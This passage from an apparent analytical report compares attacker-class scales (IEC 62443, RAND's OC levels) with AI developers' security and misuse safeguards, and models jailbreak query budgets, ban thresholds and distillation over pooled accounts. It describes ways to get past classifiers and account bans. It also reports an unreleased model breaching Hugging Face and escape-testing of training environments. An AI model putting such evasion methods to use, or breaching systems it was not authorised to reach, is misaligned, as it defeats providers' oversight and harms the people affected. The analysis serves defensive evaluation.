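A single number would hide most of this. The target zone could be called SL 3 after its highest value or SL 1 after its lowest, and neither label would help a buyer. Vectors also can't always be ranked. A product with strong authentication and weak availability is neither better nor worse than one with weak authentication and strong availability. The same problem arises for any grade that combines an AI attacker's queries, access and fine-tuning rights.

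### One requirement at four levels

Part 3-3 starts with basic requirements and adds *requirement enhancements* at higher levels. For example, SR 1.1 covers identifying and authenticating human users. O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard* lists three enhancements for it: unique identification, multifactor authentication for untrusted networks, and multifactor authentication for all networks. Multifactor authentication requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a one-time code.

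The component version, CR 1.1, differs slightly. The wording used here comes from CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment that would align Part 4-2 with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

| Level | Whole control system (SR 1.1) | Single component (CR 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Identify and authenticate all human users; a group can share an account | The same |
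| SL 2 | Identify each person uniquely | The same |
| SL 3 | Also require multifactor authentication over untrusted networks | Also require multifactor authentication on every interface that people use |
| SL 4 | Require multifactor authentication on all networks | Nothing further |

The steps make sense as defences because a shared account keeps out passers-by, separate accounts let an investigator trace an action to one person, and a second factor stops someone who has only a stolen password.

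The match with the attacker descriptions is much looser. An SL 2 attacker, who has simple means and generic skills, could log in with a stolen password. SR 1.1 doesn't require a second factor until SL 3, so at SL 2 it doesn't stop this attack by itself. Other rules may stop it, for example by letting a plant refuse unapproved remote connections.

CR 1.1 sets the same requirements for a component at SL 3 and at SL 4, the highest level. The draft's guidance gives text messages and email as examples of additional factors. An intelligence service can plausibly intercept a text message, so a component that relies on one could meet this requirement at SL 4 without stopping an attacker with extended resources.

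The same thing happens across the draft. In its summary table, only five requirements apply at SL 4 but not at SL 3:

- limits on how long passwords for software and devices stay valid
- approval by two people
- protection of the time source
- proof of who did what for all users, not just human ones
- audit records on media that can't be overwritten

These are sensible precautions against strong attackers. Two-person approval, for example, means that bribing one employee isn't enough. But all five fall under the first three foundational requirements. For the other four (confidentiality, data flow, response to events and availability), the table lists the same requirements at SL 3 and SL 4, although SL 4 is meant to protect against a stronger attacker.

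Industrial safety also limits what the standard can demand. ISAGCA explains that access control must not prevent *essential functions*, such as a safety shutdown or an operator's ability to see and control the equipment. For example, a login screen could cause harm by delaying an emergency stop.

### Functions without a measured attack

An assessor finds the achieved level by checking a design against the list for completeness. IEC uses the word "checklist" for this step. Part 3-3 specifies which functions a system needs but not how to build them. IEC defends this as leaving suppliers free to compete and innovate.

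An IEC 62443 level depends on which functions are present, and nobody has to show that an attacker of the stated class would be stopped. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, a working attack can cause a product to fail evaluation.

The pass-number terminal from the Common Criteria example shows the difference. Part 3-3's rule on failed logins, SR 1.11, is the same at all four levels. The system must be able to limit consecutive failed attempts within a configurable period and then refuse access. The terminal has such a lockout, and if an administrator could adjust its settings, it would meet SR 1.11 even at SL 4. Yet a layman can get in within days by spacing out guesses so that the lockout never starts. The separate rule on password strength might disallow the short pass numbers, but SR 1.11 would still allow the weak lockout.

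Suppliers test their products under Part 4-1, on secure development, which includes vulnerability and penetration testing. The CENELEC draft would tie this testing more closely to evaluation by adding three cumulative *security test grades*. Grade 1 consists mostly of automated scans by tools that don't log in to the product. Grade 2 adds scans by tools that do log in. Grade 3 adds manual penetration testing by experienced people, customised tests with malformed input, heavier load tests and an analysis of the compiled software.

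This is an improvement, but it still doesn't measure resistance to SL 3 or SL 4 attackers. The supplier selects the grade and arranges the tests, and the evaluator examines the records and judges whether the grade suits the product's risk assessment. Under the draft, manual penetration testers should have documented experience and cover several routes of attack for a "reasonable" time. Their resources don't have to match those of the attacker in the claimed level, whereas Clymer and colleagues ask this of their red team. The product passes if the supplier has corrected each flaw or explained why it is irrelevant, and no remaining flaw poses more than the acceptable risk.

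CENELEC's draft also weakens the definition of a level. In the 2013 wording, SL 3 means "protection against" violation by the stated attacker. Under the draft, SL 3 would reduce "at minimum the risk" of misuse by that attacker, and a security level would be a set of measures that supports a degree of risk reduction. ISAGCA gives a much stronger general definition, in which a level measures confidence that a system is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. The draft's wording is the most accurate of the three, since having the right functions can reduce risk but can't establish that the system has no flaws.

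The checklist has practical advantages. Two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a product supports multifactor authentication than on whether an attack needs 13 points or 14. An owner can also use the lists to write a purchase order before there is a product to test against attacks.

### Attackers or consequences

PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a short web page, objects to defining levels by attacker because managers have to weigh security against other risks to the company, and they can't judge from an attacker's skills and resources how much they could lose. According to PERA, many corporations define the levels by consequence instead. SL 1 means at worst a nuisance alarm that someone has to investigate, SL 2 means slower production or more scrap, SL 3 means halted production or damaged equipment, and SL 4 means a risk of death or the destruction of major equipment.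 The company can estimate the cost of each outcome and compare it with the cost of prevention. PERA gives no figures for how many corporations do this.

A stronger argument for consequence-based levels is that weak attackers can cause severe harm. Someone with generic skills can download a published exploit and shut down a plant that an expert would have needed months to break into without it. The harm may not even be deliberate. ISAGCA's list of notable incidents includes WannaCry, a self-spreading program that hit health care, car makers and many other organisations in 2017. Its makers didn't pick those victims individually, so for an infected factory the incident was close to the "coincidental" violation that defines SL 1.

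Under IEC 62443, owners already consider consequences when they set the target. The process in Part 3-2 starts with an initial risk assessment, which draws on the company's industrial hazard analyses and its corporate risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood with severity. If the risk to a zone exceeds what the company tolerates, the owner carries out a detailed assessment. The result is a target level for each zone and conduit and an estimate of the remaining risk. An explosion therefore counts for more than a nuisance alarm, and managers can compare security risks with the company's other risks on the same grid.

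This answers PERA's objection well in principle. In practice, the owner decides how much weight to give consequences, because Part 3-2 doesn't prescribe a method and includes the risk matrix only as an example. There is no fixed rule for whether a possible death requires SL 3 or only SL 2.

A scale based only on consequences has the opposite gap. It would put a boiler that no network reaches at SL 4 because the boiler could explode, but it wouldn't indicate which protections the boiler needs. Using the same labels for both scales is also risky. A manager who uses SL 3 to mean "production could stop" might buy a controller certified to SL 3 and assume the two match.

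The risk assessment deals less well with published exploits. An owner can respond to one by raising the target security level, but that adds functions without removing the flaw. An exploit that bypasses the login screen works however many factors the login requires. Part 3-3 relies on the owner to install security patches under a separate part of the series. ISAGCA notes that industrial systems go longer between maintenance than office systems. A plant that stops for maintenance once a year could therefore run for months with a flaw that a layman can exploit, even if it has every function on the SL 4 list.

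## Attacker classes already used for AI models

AI developers already state which attackers they defend against. They describe people who try to steal a model's weights more precisely than people who misuse the model through its ordinary interface. The most detailed classes come from RAND. Its security levels, like those of IEC 62443, pair a type of attacker with a list of protective measures, but RAND also specifies each type's team size, time and budget.

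### RAND's five categories of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted hacking operations into five categories of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | one, with some professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | nothing |
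| OC2: professional opportunists | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
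| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | infrastructure and access built over decades |

Each row sets an upper limit on capability, as an attacker class requires. An operation counts as OC2 if it is roughly no more capable than one competent hacker with a few weeks and $10,000. The budget covers a single operation, not everything the attacker owns. RAND points out that a state that has already built its tools pays much less for one more attack than the attack would cost from scratch, so the estimated cost of an attack can make a system look safer than it is.

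The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. A gang with $100,000 is well over the OC2 limit, so it falls into OC3 with gangs that have ten times as much.

The highest OC levels include stronger attacks than Common Criteria covers. An attack that needs an expert and the full year available to an OC4 team scores 25 points, which is outside even AVA_VAN.5.

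RAND put funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and access on one scale, with each category including the capacities of those below it. Insiders don't fit this scale well, because an angry researcher may have no more money than an amateur but can already open files that a criminal syndicate would need months to reach. RAND placed insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. This helps with budgeting, but it means that OC3 doesn't describe any single attacker.

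### From attackers to security levels

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five attacker categories, so an SL3 system can likely thwart OC3 operations. To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to bribery, and had experts rate each route's feasibility for each category from 1 to 5. A defence against a route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

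SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers and brings in outside reviewers. SL3 adds a programme against insiders, software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and a second independent layer of security. SL4 requires four such layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for production use, a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible".

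RAND's wording is more cautious for the highest security levels. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state groups, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. A system that thwarts most operations can still be breached, because the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If one state aimed 20 of them at the same developer and 90% failed, two would still succeed.

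RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were divided on the top two levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND doesn't present its lists as a certification standard. Like the IEC 62443 checklists, they mostly specify measures rather than tests against a stated attacker, although from SL3 upwards they include test attacks by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the design and code.

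### Revisions since 2024

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. It kept the five attacker categories unchanged, renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5, and added insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It also added six attack routes to those from the earlier work, because an insight can leak in a conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. Its experts judged several routes, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, feasible even for an OC1 amateur.

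Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. A developer's claim that it "defends against OC4" is therefore incomplete unless the developer names the asset. Others have started to write detailed requirements for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on RAND's definition of that level and applies it to AI data centres.

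Advances in AI make it harder to justify leaving the attacker categories unchanged. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, if given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction. One person with $10,000 is still an OC2 attacker by definition, but with such a model, the attacks within their reach are probably no longer those that RAND's experts had in mind in 2024. The SL2 measures are based on those experts' ratings. RAND did warn that its scores described current feasibility and might change substantially.

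### The thieves that developers name

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most explicit account of which attackers its safeguards don't cover. In May 2025 it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and described the security half as protecting the model's weights against non-state attackers. That month it also changed a footnote so that the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

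The 2025 policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level backing and state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic's reason was that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This is an unusual ground for a bounded-adversary assumption, because the excluded attackers may well be able to steal the weights but would supposedly gain little from them. The argument works only if they keep the weights to themselves, since a state that has no use for them could still leak or sell them to people who do.

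Narrowing the attacker class is also the easiest way to meet a standard. Anthropic disclosed its change in a public changelog, but it made the change just as the standard first took effect, and a reader who saw only the label "ASL-3" would not have noticed.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 is organised around a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with notes on the ASLs in an appendix. In December 2026, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights, and had set up highly restricted computing clusters. Mathur describes the attackers only as "hackers", which could mean anything from OC1 to OC5.

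Google DeepMind uses RAND's ladder directly. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the security standard for misuse risks to Security Level 2+. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. These are OC3 attackers, which SL3 is meant to stop. Google therefore has some protection against OC3 without claiming to meet all of SL3, so a buyer would need to know which measures the plus sign covers. The commentary welcomes the higher standard but objects that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

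OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets safeguards by the model's capability rather than the attacker's. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Astra was the first model to be designated Critical. The thresholds measure how much damage a model could do, which is a good reason to protect it but doesn't determine which attackers the safeguards must stop. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that the security controls for High models were mostly general principles, such as "Zero Trust", which means checking every request wherever it comes from.

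OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, again sorts risks by category of harm, with tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

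The attacker in that breach was the model itself, which RAND's table doesn't list. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments where it trains new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the barriers to a misbehaving model inside the company. Unlike a table of budgets, OpenAI's test uses a real attacker of known strength. But the environment has to contain the next model, which may be stronger than the models that tested it.

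### Misuse through the interface

RAND explicitly excluded misuse of a model through legitimate access, and no equivalent set of ranked attacker classes exists for people who send requests through a chat window or an API. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case describes a novice with a stated budget, which is closer to such a class than most of what developers publish.

For ASL-3, Anthropic aimed its safeguards at universal jailbreaks relevant to its main threats, with classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information. This specifies the type of attack and content but sets no limit on the attacker's skill, time or number of attempts, so nobody could tell whether a successful jailbreak came from an attacker inside or outside the claimed class.

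When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy, it acknowledged that making its models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. This in effect excludes state-level actors from the attackers its safeguards are expected to withstand, though Anthropic didn't describe it that way.

Anthropic has also tried to measure the attackers it can simulate. It runs a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants together, limited to the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from April to September.

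"Several hundred bounty hunters" is a better attacker class than "sophisticated actors" because it refers to people who tried. But bounty hunters work for a reward and within the programme's rules, and a person with a hostile purpose may be more patient. Anthropic set the goal because it expected to need protection against attackers stronger than its bounty could simulate, including state-sponsored teams. Matching the bounty is a step towards that protection but doesn't yet measure resistance to such a team. Anthropic also made the comparison itself.

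### Naming attackers without grading them

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires each signatory to define a *Security Goal*, which states the threat actors that its security measures are meant to withstand, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for company safety frameworks based mainly on the chapter of the Code that contains this requirement.

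The Security Goal puts the bounded-adversary assumption in writing, where a regulator can question it. The signatory still chooses the attackers, much as the writer of a Common Criteria security target does, and the Code provides no common scale for them. A developer that names "insiders" might mean a careless employee or one recruited by an intelligence service, so two developers could name the same actors and spend very different amounts on stopping them. Stating the goal in RAND's categories would remove much of this ambiguity for theft, but not for misuse.

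In its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include disrupting a system, corrupting its output, extracting private information and, for generative models, getting around restrictions on use. Capabilities include sending queries, controlling some of the training data and modifying the model. Knowledge ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to *black-box*, where the attacker can only query it.

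These are the properties that matter for misuse, but NIST doesn't grade them. Its taxonomy puts attackers with query access in the same category whether they send ten requests or ten million. An evaluator can use the taxonomy to describe an attacker, but not to decide which of two attackers is stronger or which attackers a claim of resistance should cover.

RAND's attacker categories give amounts only for staff, time and money. Suppose two OC2 attackers each have $10,000 and three weeks. One has a chat account that the provider can close. The other has downloaded a model with published weights and can retrain it privately until it stops refusing. Both are in the same category, although the first may get nothing from the model and the second faces almost no obstacle.

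A dollar budget is also a poor substitute for a query limit. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, an OC1 amateur's $1,000 pays for at least 200,000 attempts of a thousand tokens each. Providers may charge more than their own costs, but even at ten times the price the amateur could afford 20,000. RAND's SL3 list does include a cap on queries per set of credentials. RAND meant it to stop thieves from reconstructing a model from its answers, and an attacker with fifty accounts gets fifty times the allowance.

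## Limiting the attacker by number of queries

A *query budget* is the number of attempts an attacker can make against a model in a stated period. It serves the same purpose as q, the query limit in Bellare and colleagues' definition of secure encryption. For a model behind an API, it is also the limit the provider controls best.

### What counts as an attempt

The natural unit is one message that the system answers or refuses. Providers may instead limit tokens, spending or requests per hour, and an evaluator has to convert these limits into attempts.

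An attacker's budget in dollars is a poor guide to how many queries they can make. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an automated attack on the classifiers that guard Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifier, and took 800,000 queries and cost about $210 against OpenAI's. At these prices, a query costs at most a twentieth of a cent, so RAND's amateur attacker could afford about ten times as many attempts as RAND's own cost estimate implied.

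Working hours limit how many queries a person can make, but a program can run continuously. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people paid to attack a version of Anthropic's classifiers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. At that pace, one person would need about five months of full-time work to make 100,000 attempts. A program could make that many in a day if the provider allowed it.

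The evaluator also has to state whether the budget covers one harmful request or a whole campaign. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, so a full run against one model could take 1.59 million attempts.

### If every attempt had the same chance

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in q attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^q. When p is 1 in 100,000, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success with 1,000 attempts and about a 63% chance with 100,000. A system that is safe against an attacker with a small budget of attempts can therefore be weak against one with a larger budget.

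A tester can work backwards from an attacker's query budget to the number of trials needed. If n attempts in a row fail, the success rate per attempt, p, is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 failures in a row put it below about 1%. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and comes from accepting a 1-in-20 chance of error.) To claim that an attacker with 1,000 queries has less than a 1% chance of success, the tester has to show that p is at most about 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without a success. At this 1% target, the tester needs 300 trials for every query in the attacker's budget, so a budget of 100,000 queries would need 30 million trials.

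If one trial succeeds, the tester needs about 470,000 trials in total to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the flaw instead, the count strictly starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

Cunningham and colleagues report the numbers needed to try this on real safeguards. Their testers had to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight that were at least half as complete as those from a model without safeguards. The last two columns below show the results of the simple formula for the reported counts.

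| Classifier system | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts, at the observed rate | Highest chance consistent with the data (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Classifier that reads answers together with requests | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Cheap screen followed by a stronger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
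| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5% | 2.4% |

For none of the four systems do the data support a claim that an attacker has under a 1% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. The production system has the lowest observed success rate, but its testers made the fewest attempts, so the data allow a higher true rate than for the third system. Even if the production system were no better than the previous generation, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing at most one success in 198,000 attempts. It may well be the best of the four, but these counts don't establish that.

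The attempts weren't independent either. The person who broke the production system needed 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the average pace, not 198,000. The overall rate combines this person's attempts with those of people who found nothing. If 20 people attack a system and share ideas, counting 20 trials may be more accurate than counting 300,000. Even if all 20 fail, the success rate among such people could still be about 15%.

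Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran into the same problem while testing a monitor for suspicious traffic. The monitor raised no false alarms in 960 test windows, which would put its false alarm rate below about 0.3% by the rule of 3/n. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week resemble each other. Counting weeks instead of windows, Khilar could only put the rate below about 12%.

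### Easy requests and hard ones

Success rates also differ between requests, which changes the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024. Asking once in plain words worked for 0.6% of the requests, up to 100 automated attempts per request worked for 41%, and up to 10,000 worked for 78%. If every request had the same p, the result at 100 attempts would imply a p of about 1 in 190, and practically all the requests would have succeeded within 1,000 attempts. Instead, more than a fifth still failed after 10,000, because the easier requests had succeeded early and the harder ones remained.

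These attacks were also cheap. Making up to 100 attempts per request against OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $9 and worked for half of the requests.

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the results well, with the negative logarithm of the success rate inversely proportional to a fixed power of the number of attempts. They used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000 for text requests, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

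*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) explains the curve by assuming that each request has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1). The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks roughly like N^−α, where α depends on how many very hard requests there are. If the success rate measured at n attempts is S, the forecast success rate at a larger N is 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α.

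Suppose half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast is then that about 80% succeed within 1,000 attempts, and an attacker would need about 32,000 attempts per request to reach 95%. The simple model, fitted to the same 50%, would predict 95% after only about 430 attempts.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (their introduction gives 1.25), against 12.04 for a naive baseline. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. An evaluator who tests each request once can therefore pick the wrong attack as the strongest.

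The flattening curve is less reassuring than it looks because it averages over a list of requests, and an attacker who would be satisfied with any of several harmful answers can start with the easiest. The fitted values are specific to one set of requests, one attack and one model, as Feng and colleagues stress. The method also needs some successes to fit. If every trial fails, as a developer hopes, the best-fitting estimate of the success rate is zero.

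*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) avoids this last problem by measuring probabilities directly instead of waiting for a success. A developer can often calculate the probability that a model will answer a given query with a particular harmful sentence, even if that probability is one in a million. If query i has probability pᵢ of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). A few of the worst queries usually account for most of that chance. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in a test set, fit a straight line to them on a suitable scale, and extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

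They tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to worry, but a forecast of 1% can't support a certificate if the true chance could easily be 20%. Most of the experiments also tracked one specific sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words.

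Researchers still dispute the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and that the apparent switch to much faster growth at large budgets is due to the limited size of the test sets. This is plausible, because once the budget is big enough to get the hardest request in a test set answered, no unanswered requests remain, whereas a larger set would probably include harder ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that Hughes and colleagues drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so their trials weren't quite independent. These are reasons to distrust forecasts far beyond the number of attempts actually made.

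### Attackers who learn from failure

All of these methods assume that an attacker's later attempts are no better than the first. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. In UK AISI's tests, unguided repetition failed entirely, even against basic classifiers, so a tester who relied on it could have run hundreds of thousands of trials without a success. UK AISI's attack used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. Against Anthropic's classifiers, it raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic extra prompting. The same jailbreak also worked on questions that had not been used to develop it.

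Beyond the queries, the attack took UK AISI months of research and development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. An evaluator who graded the attack by its $330 bill would badly underestimate the effort. But the queries were necessary, and a provider that had stopped the attacker after 25,000 queries would probably have prevented this attack.

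*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proposes that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept and I is the number of bits each reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know. If ε is 1% and each reply reveals a hundredth of a bit, the minimum is about 660 queries.

The formula can't be right in general. Suppose the attacker wants the answer to a yes-or-no question and a single reply reveals it with certainty. That reply carries one bit, and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of almost seven. The proof works when there are very many possible answers, as when an attacker tries to reconstruct a long hidden text. For jailbreaks, which Kaneko and Baldwin treat as yes-or-no, the proof doesn't establish a minimum number of queries that an evaluator could rely on.

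Kaneko and Baldwin found that, across seven models, the number of queries an adaptive attack needed was inversely proportional to the estimated information in each reply. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model gave to its words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. A limit of 1,000 queries could therefore work for one product but be far too high for another that reveals more. Kaneko and Baldwin capped attacks at 2,000 queries, so the figures don't extend to well-guarded systems.

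### Enforcing the limit

Providers count queries by account. A *rate limit* caps how much an account can send in a given time, so making many queries takes longer. At 1,000 requests a day, one account needs 100 days to send 100,000 requests, but 100 accounts need only one day.

Flags and bans limit an attacker more, because they target suspicious requests. When a classifier catches a request, the provider records a *flag*, and an account with too many flags loses access. Suppose classifiers flag 20% of an attacker's attempts and the provider bans an account after five flags. Each account then lasts 25 attempts on average, so 100,000 attempts use up about 4,000 accounts. An attacker making q attempts needs about q × f/b accounts, where f is the share of attempts flagged and b is the number of flags that triggers a ban. If the attacker lowers the flagged share to 2%, the same 100,000 attempts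 take about 400 accounts.

The provider can't make its rule for banning accounts too strict, because classifiers also flag innocent people. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it flagged 0.05% of requests. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 requests a month would get a flag every two months on average. If flags fell at random, only about one such customer in 6,000 would get five flags in any one month. At the 0.38% rate of an earlier version, a third would. In practice, flags probably cluster on people such as toxicologists, so someone needs to review bans even if the classifier is accurate.

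If the provider never deleted old flags, the customer in this example would lose the account after about ten months. But if the count resets every month, an attacker can stop at four flags each month and keep the account, much as the attacker in the Common Criteria pass-number example spaces out guesses to avoid the lock. That allows about 20 attempts per account per month, so the 100,000 attempts would take 5,000 accounts for a month or about 420 for a year.

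The number of accounts limits an attacker only if accounts are hard to get. Clymer and colleagues therefore include identity checks among their example safeguards, so that a banned person has trouble returning and risks attracting suspicion. They propose measuring the effect of these checks separately. During the main test, the developer doesn't ban red team members, since that would waste their time, but tells them when a ban would have happened and adds a penalty to their hours. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

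If creating an account takes 15 minutes, creating 4,000 adds 1,000 hours to the attack. An attacker might buy accounts instead. Clymer and colleagues' novice attacker has less than $30,000, so they could buy 4,000 accounts only if each cost less than $7.50. An evaluation should therefore include the price of a working account, and the evaluator should recheck it periodically, as they would a published vulnerability.

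Updates may also hinder a patient attacker. In the same example, the developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found, so what an attacker learned in January may not work in March.

### Pooled accounts and missing counters

The query limit works best when one provider serves the model, knows who its customers are and monitors what they send. Several of these conditions already fail in practice.

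Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Most distillation requests look harmless one at a time, unlike requests for help with a weapon, but the same accounts could be used for either. At 25 attempts each, 24,000 accounts provide 600,000 attempts, close to the number UK AISI used against Anthropic's classifiers. UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, and its attack probably drew flags on far more than 20% of attempts. If half were flagged, an attacker subject to the five-flag rule would have needed about 66,000 accounts. Getting that many would be a serious obstacle for an individual but perhaps not for a company or a state.

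The companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Per-account counts therefore don't measure the attacker's total activity. If an attacker spreads 1,000 attempts evenly over 20,000 accounts and classifiers flag 200, there is one flag per hundred accounts, and no account comes near five. Banning an account may also cut off the reseller's innocent customers while the attacker continues through the other accounts.

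In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA jointly warned about distillation by Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, the tactics they list include spreading requests over different accounts, models, cloud providers and resellers, which makes the total harder to count. If a developer sells the same model through its own API and two cloud platforms, and each keeps its own count, an attacker's real query budget is three times the stated one. CyberInsider reports that the agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that hit their usage limits immediately, automated activity around the clock, and consumer subscriptions with the traffic of a large company.

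A provider can also look for groups of accounts that behave alike, which is close to what UK AISI recommends. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that defences which look for suspicious query patterns within one account fail when the attacker has several. Khilar tested both approaches on real chat logs, with simulated distillation campaigns spread over 50 accounts. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns, while a monitor that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

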